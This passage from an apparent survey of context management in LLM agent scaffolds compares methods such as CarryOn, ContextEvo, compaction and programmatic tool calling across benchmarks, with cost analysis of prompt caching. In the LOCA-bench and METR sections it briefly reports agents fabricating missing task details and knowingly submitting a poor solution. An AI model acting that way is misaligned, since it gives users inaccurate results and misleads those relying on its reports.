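AdaCoM's deletions are permanent, so it has the usual problem of discarding details before it is clear which ones will matter. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing all tool results and choosing again at every step which parts to put in the context. The scaffold splits the results into small pieces, such as single records. A selector with 0.6 billion parameters gives each piece two scores, one for its relevance to the current situation and one for the probability that the agent will use it in its next action. The scaffold always keeps the latest step in the context. It fills the rest of a budget of about 16,000 characters with the most relevant older pieces, then adds any other older piece that the selector gives at least a 50% chance of being used in the next action. The agent also keeps a note of up to 128 words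 and punctuation marks on what it has finished and what comes next.

The selector learned from successful runs, where pieces the agent later used counted as good choices. In 40% of test runs, it brought back a piece it had left out earlier. In the room-booking example, a selector like this could restore the reference when the agent needs it 100 steps later, without the agent having to search for it.

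CarryOn raised the average success rate from 62.4% with the full history to 75.7% across three benchmarks and three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Full history | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 168 | 54.2% | 78.8% |
| OfficeBench (office work) | 95 | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer support) | 40 | 72.5% | 80.8% |

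CarryOn's learned selector seems to account for only a small part of its gain. On AppWorld with Claude Sonnet 5, success rose from 43.5% with the full history to 79.8% with CarryOn. When Li and colleagues replaced the selector with a rule that kept the most recent pieces, success was 76.2%, a loss of six tasks. Removing the agent's progress note lowered success to 66.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary scaffold design, namely keeping short pieces of evidence and a separate progress note. Each figure comes from a single run, so even the ranking of the smaller differences is uncertain.

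All three models used the same selector on a given benchmark without further training. But each benchmark had its own selector, so we don't know how well one would work on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### ContextEvo: rewriting the rules after each round

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, train no model at all. Their method, ContextEvo, starts from an open-source scaffold called Pi-agent and improves its rules for handling context. These rules cover how tool results enter the context, how the scaffold maintains the history, and what it shares with subagents. Each round has three stages:

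1. The agent attempts a set of tasks. The same model then reads through the records page by page and reconstructs what was in the context at important decisions.
2. It looks for failures in which information was missing, damaged, buried or mixed with misleading material. In unclear cases, it goes back to one decision, edits only the context, and samples the next action several times with and without the edit.
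3. It changes the rules that the evidence points to, and the next round starts with the new scaffold.

The replay in stage 2 matters because a run may have failed for reasons unrelated to context. Without the replay, one round of changes raised the score to 48.6% on the terminal tasks that the rules came from, slightly above the full method's 47.0%. On the other terminal tasks, the score was only 35.3%, compared with 43.1% for the full method. The rules had apparently become too specific to the runs that produced them.

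The table shows percentage scores before and after two rounds, with each model's weights unchanged. GPT-5.6-Luna is an OpenAI model, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, whose scaffold can also run other models.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long terminal tasks | 41.7 → 45.3 | 30.3 → 34.3 | 37.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 64.6 → 71.7 | 13.3 → 14.2 | 44.3 |
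| BrowseComp-Plus (hard questions) | 82.2 → 88.5 | 37.9 → 42.0 | 60.1 |

These figures include the tasks that ContextEvo learned from. On the remaining tasks, DeepSeek gained 3.0 to 4.6 points, which on BrowseComp-Plus means three more right answers out of 98. GPT-5.6-Luna got only one more right there. The method probably helps a little, but the gains on new tasks are so small that luck could explain much of them.

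The content of the rules depends more on the type of task than on the model. Rules from the terminal tasks helped both models on those tasks but lowered their scores on DeepSWE. AdaCoM's managers, by contrast, differed from agent to agent on the same questions. A developer may therefore need to revise the rules when an agent's tasks change, and adjust the degree of compression when its model changes.

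### Models trained to work across compactions

AI companies have made the largest effort to train models for a scaffold. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced that model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". Codex compacts a session as often as needed, and OpenAI saw the model work on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

The published scores don't show how much this training helped. The model fixed 77.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but it also ran at a higher level of reasoning effort. OpenAI gave no results for the new model without compaction.

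METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found no benefit from running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, its maker's scaffold. In METR's own scaffold, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. In Codex, the estimated task length was below one hour, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. These findings are preliminary because the task sets were not identical. METR had also worked much longer on its own scaffold, and it suspects Codex suits a somewhat different kind of work.

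OpenAI credited compaction for the better performance of its next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on long coding tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By July 2026, OpenAI described compaction as part of how it trains and deploys its models in general. The company also keeps a model's private reasoning in the history from one step to the next.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that a scaffold that does neither can lower a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to learn the rules by trying things. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this scaffold, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction. With those changes, the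 model also wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out each game again at every move.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeated the comparison with a newer model on games that are not public. By then, the standard scaffold let a model choose which notes to carry forward.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
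| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its maker's context management, Astra did almost perfectly at every setting, and extra reasoning made little difference. The last row shows a 61-point gap between the two scaffolds with reasoning turned off. There should be little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so most of the gap probably comes from how the scaffolds handle the rest of the history.

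Better models also mattered. In the standard scaffold, the best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a difference that reflects changes to both the model and the scaffold.

### Whether "scaffold or model" is still a choice

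OpenAI's explanation is that its models do best in the conditions they trained for. *Beyond Skill Evolution* reports results consistent with this. On DeepSWE, moving from Pi-agent to Codex raised GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 13.3% to 44.3% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 64.6% to 55.8%. Neither scaffold is better for both models, and ranking the models by their scores in one scaffold would be misleading. Codex also differs from Pi-agent in its tools and instructions, so we can't attribute these opposite effects entirely to context handling.

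But a good scaffold can also help a model that wasn't trained on it. CarryOn improved three models from different companies without changing any of them. The vendor of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports that the toolkit's scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Vendors' results for their own products call for some caution. If the result holds up, a model doesn't need OpenAI's training to gain as much from a scaffold as Astra did. The standard scaffold may leave out history that any model would need.

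Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model, one with compaction and one with a long plain history, and testing each copy in both scaffolds. If each copy did best in the scaffold it was trained in, training would have specialized the copies to their scaffolds. If both did best with compaction, most of the gain would come from the compaction scaffold. None of these projects published such a test.

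Until someone does, it makes little sense to treat a model trained for compaction and its scaffold as competing fixes. Developers who use a closed model can't undo its training, so it is sensible for them to start with the context handling its maker trained it to use. METR's result gives developers a reason to test that setup on their own tasks before relying on it.

Training can make a model better at writing notes and choosing when to search earlier context windows, but the scaffold still has to store the text. Almost a year after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. So in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones, much as other scaffolds already allowed with memory files and searchable logs.

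## Experiments that change only the scaffold or only the model

Researchers can measure the effect of changing only the scaffold or only the model, and they don't have to train anything to do it. They run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks and arrange the scores in a grid. They then compare one model's scores across scaffolds, or different models' scores in the same scaffold.

### Why the two effects may not add up

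*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crosses four open-weight models with five ways of handling context and four window sizes. The table compares the smallest and largest Nemotron-3 models on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Without context management, a run fails as soon as it exceeds the context window.

| Model | 32,000 tokens, no management | 32,000 tokens, summaries | 128,000 tokens, no management | 128,000 tokens, summaries |
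|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |

Suppose a team with the small window switches to the larger model and adds summaries. Its score rises by 49 points, from 9.4% to 58.4%. If the team adds summaries first, the summaries add 14.4 points and the new model adds the other 34.6. If it changes the model first, the score drops by 3 points, and summaries then add 52. Either change could therefore get credit for most of the gain, depending on the order. The order matters much less with the large window, because the model adds at least 35 of the 41 points either way.

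The interaction is so large in the small window because most unmanaged runs there made little progress. Averaged over the four models, 79% of them overflowed, so the larger model's greater skill seldom made a difference. Summaries removed that problem for both models, but only the larger one could then fix most of the bugs.

A poor fit between a model and its tools can also produce an interaction. When Fan and colleagues replaced their file and search tools with a bare command line, the 30B model fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, but the 550B model rose from 65.8% to 69.4%. The small model often called tools that no longer existed, while the large one combined several operations in a single command. Scores near 100% can hide a scaffold's effect, because a model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five points.

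### LOCA-bench: the same instructions with more data

Fan and colleagues shrank the window while keeping the tasks the same, whereas Zeng and colleagues, in LOCA-bench, added data while keeping the instructions the same. They adapted the benchmark's 15 tasks, including the exam spreadsheet, from an older benchmark called Toolathlon. The agents work with local copies of services such as Canvas, email and the online-shop software WooCommerce, so a program can fill them with as many courses, messages or products as the test requires.

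Zeng and colleagues used seven data sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They generated five versions of every task at each size, which makes 75 samples per size and 525 in all. A script checks the finished spreadsheet or database and scores each run 1 or 0. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for four of the seven models, all in a plain ReAct loop.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
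|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 24 points at the smallest data size but trails it at the two largest, so which model is better depends on the size. Opus 4.5's smaller context window explains part of this, but overflow can't explain Gemini's decline. With 128,000 tokens of data, Gemini's average run used about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window, and its success rate had already fallen by two thirds.

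The individual failures look like carelessness. In one run, the agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified, and stopped. In another, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

### What different scaffolds added

Zeng and colleagues then kept the data at 128,000 tokens and changed the scaffold. In one change, which they call context awareness, the scaffold uses "space notices" after every tool call to show the model how much of its context window is left.

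| Change to the plain loop | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Space notices | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Programmatic tool calling is the only change that gave all three models a sizable gain. It also shortened their runs, from 141,000 tokens to 102,000 for GPT-5.2. A program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue in a loop, so the agent is less likely to stop after the first 100 products. Compaction let DeepSeek continue for almost 1.5 million tokens on average, but the model completed only two more of the 75 tasks.

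GPT-5.2 led DeepSeek by 28.0 points in the plain loop and by 25.3 points when both models called tools through code, so the effects of the model and of programmatic tool calling were nearly additive. Memory files widened the lead to 36.0 points because they helped GPT-5.2 and hurt DeepSeek. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the strongest models benefit more from these techniques. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's losses amount to two runs with memory files and five with space notices, which could be chance.

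The best scaffold added 10.6 points for GPT-5.2, 12.0 for Gemini and 13.3 for DeepSeek. With its best scaffold, DeepSeek scored slightly higher than Gemini in the plain loop but still far below GPT-5.2. A good scaffold could therefore make up for a modest difference between models, but not a large one.

Opus 4.5 shows how much depends on the details of a scaffold. Because of the cost, Zeng and colleagues tested it in fewer setups:

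| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 34.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues' programmatic tool calling | 40.0% |
| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | 49.3% |
| Claude Agent, Anthropic's full scaffold | 26.7% |

The best and worst scaffolds differed by 22.6 points, more than the 17.4 points that separated Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the plain loop. Two versions of the same technique differed by 9.3 points. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to the scaffold Claude was trained in, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to check this.

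A scaffold with more features also gives the model more ways to fail. The Claude Agent scaffold includes compaction, search and subagents, and Opus 4.5 used the subagents badly. On Canvas tasks, it started many of them to collect quiz and assignment details but didn't give them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in an already long context, and eventually made up some of the details.

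### Newer results on LOCA-bench

A full scaffold can also help a lot. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash on 75 LOCA-bench samples. The model completed 17 in a ReAct loop, 32 in Claude Code (a close relative of the Claude Agent scaffold), and 38 in the paper's own scaffold, VISTA, which shows the model the size and age of every block of its context and lets it move blocks to files. So a Google model did much better in Anthropic's software than in a plain loop, while Anthropic's own Opus 4.5 had done worse. Whether a scaffold helps a model evidently doesn't depend only on whether the same company made both.

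*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested four scaffolds with the newer model Qwen3.8-Max. The paper's own scaffold, Scroll, keeps the full history in a log outside the context window and lets the model search and process it with code.

| Scaffold for Qwen3.8-Max | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Removed history with a recall tool | 88.0% | 66.7% |
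| Programmatic tool calling | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll | 89.3% | 86.7% |

With 128,000 tokens of data, where Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had struggled, the four scaffolds finished within two samples of each other. With twice as much data, their scores differed by as much as 21 points. Programmatic tool calling accounts for nearly all of that difference, since Scroll, which is more elaborate, completed only one more sample than programmatic tool calling did.

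The researchers also ran five other models in Scroll. At the larger size, scores ranged from 22.7% for a small Qwen model to 86.7% for Qwen3.8-Max. This 64-point range is three times the range among the scaffolds, but the comparison depends on which models and scaffolds are included. Leaving out the smallest model would narrow the range among models, and adding a plain loop might widen the range among scaffolds.

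Lin and colleagues found that stronger models score higher in Scroll. They also say that stronger models benefit more from it, but they didn't measure this, which would have required running the other five models in another scaffold too.

Scroll's headline result combines the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the model. At 256,000 tokens, Scroll beat the best published agent by 37.4 points, but that agent used a different model, MiniMax M3, in a ReAct loop. When all the scaffolds used Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll led summaries by 21.4 points and programmatic tool calling by 1.4.

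MiniMax M3's score is more useful as evidence about models. M3 completed 49.3% of the tasks at that size, while its predecessor M2.1 completed 5.3%. Both ran in a ReAct loop, so the score rose 44 points with a new model and no new scaffold technique. M3 has a window of a million tokens, compared with 200,000 for M2.1, so part of the improvement may have come from tasks no longer overflowing the window.

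### Coding agents and the value of a rerun

Reported scaffold effects on coding tasks vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% in a general-purpose one. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzes entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 15.6 points for models entered with several scaffolds and 12.0 points for scaffolds entered with several models. But different teams submitted these entries and put different amounts of work into them, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the scaffold or the model.

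Public results also rarely show how much a score changes when someone repeats the same test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, have many tools and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, offers a single command-line tool and no context management at all. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many outcomes changed between pass and fail:

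| What changed between two runs | Median share of tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching scaffolds changed no more task outcomes than rerunning the same setup. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. A test that small would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so Liu and Han also used 445 easier tasks. On those, eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than five points.

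The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the output limit. This ended 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Some very large scaffold effects may likewise come from faults. Liu and Han cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. This gap affects anyone who uses the faulty version, but it doesn't measure the value of good context handling.

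Context management made little difference in these tests. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 runs in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window, while the other two scaffolds lost at most one run that way. But most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so it would probably have failed them even without the overflow.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares also depend on what was tested, and including a much weaker model would have raised the model's share. The rest of the variation comes from chance and from interactions between these factors. For example, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

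Averages can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks in both Anthropic's scaffold and an outside one, and found no clear difference overall. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points better on the 19 programming-contest tasks. The margins of error are wide, especially for the contest tasks, but the difference in the scaffold's effect between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

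Model rankings may change when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although both estimates are quite uncertain.

### Terminal-Bench under two scaffolds

The official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, lists several recent models both in their makers' scaffolds and in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's team. The table gives results from May and June 2026 for version 2.1 of the benchmark.

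| Model | Maker's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Models usually score slightly higher with their maker's scaffold, but each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so most individual differences are uncertain. The pattern across the OpenAI and Anthropic models is more convincing than any single difference.

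The gap between scaffolds was larger for older models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, while its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 83.2% and 78.0%. Switching to GPT-5.5 added 5.9 points in Codex and 23.2 in Terminus 2, which cut Codex's lead from 22.5 points to 5.2. This interaction of −17.3 points fits the idea that better models depend less on their maker's scaffold. It may also be partly a ceiling effect, since scores in Codex had less room to improve.

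Whether scaffolds help stronger models more or less than weaker ones may depend on how hard the tasks are. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), complex scaffolds add less and less on familiar coding tasks as models improve, but they can help stronger models more on newer and harder tasks.

Errors in a benchmark's tasks can change which scaffold scores higher. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus 2. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, including some that had allowed too little time or memory and some whose instructions didn't match the tests. Opus 4.6 then scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2.

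The scores on version 2.1 are also bunched near the top. Terminal-Bench reports that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, were 4.9 points apart on that version but 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0. Differences between scaffolds might also widen on harder tasks.

The more recent leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists each model with only one scaffold, so it doesn't show how changing the scaffold affects a model's score. Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% in Codex, but the gap could come from the model, the scaffold or the combination. The leaderboard does allow comparisons between models in the same scaffold. Ten models ran in Claude Code, and their scores range from 12.4% for Sonnet 5 to 64.8% for Opus 5.5, although their reasoning settings weren't all the same.

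### METR's comparison and LOCA-bench

In February 2026, METR published a comparison of its own scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It ran Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice before each action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR then estimated each combination's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time.

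METR repeatedly resampled its results and compared the time horizons in each sample to see how much of the differences chance could explain. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

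METR's notes on individual runs suggest why the commercial scaffolds didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI built these scaffolds mainly for people who check in on the agent's work, but nobody did that in METR's tests.

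The LOCA-bench results partly match METR's, because Anthropic's full scaffold didn't beat ReAct there either. The choice of scaffold did change Opus 4.5's score on LOCA-bench by more than 20 points, but the large gains came from programmatic tool calling, which METR did not test separately.

The tasks also differ. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR measures their length by how long they take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that searching for needles in a ten-million-word haystack doesn't count as a long task, because many people or model calls could split the work. LOCA-bench's tasks get larger mainly through added courses, emails and products, which code can go through in a loop. Coding agents with a command line can often filter output before reading it, even in a simple scaffold, so they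 have less to gain from a special filtering tool.

METR's token budgets don't control context length either, because they limit the tokens used over a whole run rather than the number in the context at one time. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens and got almost the same time horizon, so it is unlikely that Claude Code simply ran out of tokens. But this result provides little evidence about how well either scaffold works when the context window is full.

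Such pressure on the window matters a great deal. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) defines context pressure as the ratio of what a task needs to what the window holds, and raises it by shrinking the window. In the grid that Fan and colleagues built, the average benefit of context management fell steadily as the pressure eased:

| Window (tokens) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
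|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 64,000 | 15.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 96,000 | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 128,000 | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used an even smaller window, 20,480 tokens. One model fixed 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43, when its scaffold shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. If most of METR's runs fit comfortably in the model's window, the scaffolds should score about the same.

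Even long coding tasks may be a weak test of scaffolds. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods with three frontier models, all in OpenCode, on long tasks such as reproducing research papers. No method beat the default summaries, and how early compaction began made no measurable difference for the two models with million-token windows. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points but didn't affect others. As in the CliffCompaction tests, the agent can use its files to recover most of what compaction removes. Fan and colleagues likewise found that coding agents hardly ever used a tool for retrieving cleared output, and that having it didn't raise their scores. Agents can't recover a constraint from files if it appeared only in the conversation, such as a user's request halfway through a job to leave one file alone.

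## Cost, recovery and record-keeping in production

Most of the experiments so far measure how many tasks an agent completes. A company that runs agents for customers also has to pay for every call, recover from crashes and show later what an agent did. Perfect long-context reliability wouldn't remove any of these needs, because the scaffold would still have to store the history and resend it with every call.

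### What 200 turns cost

Suppose each turn of a plain loop adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 400,000 on the 200th. Over *n* turns of *a* tokens each, the total is

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

or 40.2 million tokens for 200 turns, although the agent's whole history is only 400,000 tokens long. If the scaffold holds the history under 50,000 tokens, the total can't exceed 200 × 50,000 = 10 million.

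Prompt caching changes this comparison. The provider stores the vectors the model computed for one prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses those vectors and charges less. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, cached input normally costs a tenth of the usual input price, but a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

The table compares the input cost of three ways of handling the 200-turn history, in millions of full-price tokens. The costs exclude the agent's fixed instructions and a surcharge for writing to the cache.

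| What the scaffold does | No discount | Cached input at a tenth | Cached input at a fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 40.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Drops the oldest turn every time, once past 50,000 tokens | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Cuts the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With cached input at a tenth of the price, dropping the oldest turn every time costs twice as much as keeping everything, even though the model reads less than a quarter as many tokens. The provider can reuse a prompt only up to the first change, and dropping the oldest turn changes the beginning every time. Occasional large cuts leave the existing history unchanged for 20 turns at a time, which also helped CliffCompaction save money. Writing a 5,000-token summary at each of the nine cuts, at five times the input price, would add about 0.3 million to the bottom row.

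On Fable 5.2, which charges $8 per million input tokens, keeping everything would cost about $11, while replacing large parts of the context with summaries would cost about $7. Without caching, keeping everything would cost $322. Saving about $4 is hardly worth it if the agent loses a detail it needs later.

Many real sessions are shorter than this example. The Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* (2026) averaged 52 tool calls and ended with about 62,000 tokens of context. But some are far longer. Building the test software for *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) with Claude Code took 3,610 turns over eight days. The agent read 1.66 billion tokens, 97.1% from the cache, and wrote 3.8 million. If cache reads cost a tenth of the normal input price and cache writes carry Anthropic's 25% surcharge, that input would cost about 13% of its uncached price.

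### When removing old text saves money

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when an edit pays. Let *c* be the price of a cached token relative to an uncached one. Removing *B* tokens saves *cB* on each of the *R* calls still to come. But the *S* tokens after the removed text lose their discount once, which costs an extra (1 − *c*)*S*. The edit saves money if

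*R* × *c* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *S*

In one example, the scaffold removes a 1,000-token output that has 5,000 tokens after it. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal input price, the edit costs the equivalent of 4,500 extra full-price tokens and saves 100 per call, so it takes 45 more calls to break even. At a fortieth of the normal price, it would take 195.

One common method hides all but the last ten command outputs, so it edits the history on nearly every turn. In tests of open-weight models on software bugs, this method cut costs for two Qwen models by 19% and 25% without a cache discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached input cost a tenth of the normal price.

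Hiding outputs only when the rule predicted a saving brought the same two models' costs to within 3% of doing nothing. The rule's predictions hold only if the agent acts the same way after the edit, which it often doesn't. In the coding scaffold SWE-agent, cutting history in batches or by the rule would have saved 14% to 22% if the agent's actions had stayed the same. In practice, the rule raised costs by 9.6% because runs grew from 92 steps to 116. It saved 13% with GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, leaving more steps after each edit to recover its cost.

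Yang and colleagues ran the models on their own servers and applied list prices to the token counts, so they didn't measure real bills. *Think or Remember* (2026) cites a study that found a similar result for Claude Opus and Kimi, where rewriting the context on each call reduced input tokens but raised the estimated API cost. The Qwen runs were also much shorter than the 200-turn example, so they had fewer turns in which to recover the cost of an edit.

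Keeping the beginning of the prompt stable can save money without shortening the input. In one test in *TokenPilot* (2026), this cut the cost from $8.31 to $4.35, while total input rose by about 6% and the agent's score barely changed. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), Lumer, Nizar and colleagues found that caching cut the cost of research agents by 41% to 80%, but they warn that a timestamp near the start of the prompt or a changing list of tools can prevent reuse of the cache.

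Caches also expire. On Anthropic's API, they do so by default after five minutes without use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a day of traffic from 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, so many would outlast a five-minute cache. On Opus 5.5, resuming with 300,000 tokens of history costs $0.06 if the cache is valid and $1.50 if it has expired. A one-hour cache would add about $1.20 to the cost of the 200-turn run, which is less than the cost of resuming once after the cache has expired.

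Compaction takes time as well as money. The 3,170 compactions in those traces averaged 156 seconds each. RLMs can also take minutes to find what the model alone finds in seconds.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can therefore differ greatly in cost. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites one study in which costs varied by a factor of more than 20 among agents running the same model, mostly because of caching. In another, the choice of scaffold changed tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed success rates by no more than eight points.

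### An office agent that did better with less history

*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) tested trimming context on office work at Microsoft. An agent running GPT-5 had to enter hotel bills of 4 to 23 lines in Dynamics 365, the company's business software, with a category and an amount for every charge. A task counted as complete only if the saved form had $0.00 left to assign.

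Every tool reply includes the full state of the form, which takes 500 to 3,000 tokens, so the history fills up with outdated copies. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times with each way of handling the history. GPT-4.1 played the user and answered the agent's questions. Without this simulated user, GPT-5 often stopped to ask a question and completed only 8% of the tasks.

| History kept | Tasks completed | Tokens | Hours for 50 tasks |
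|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.6 |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 535,000 | 5.4 |
| Last five tool calls and a short summary | 91.6% | 553,000 | 5.8 |

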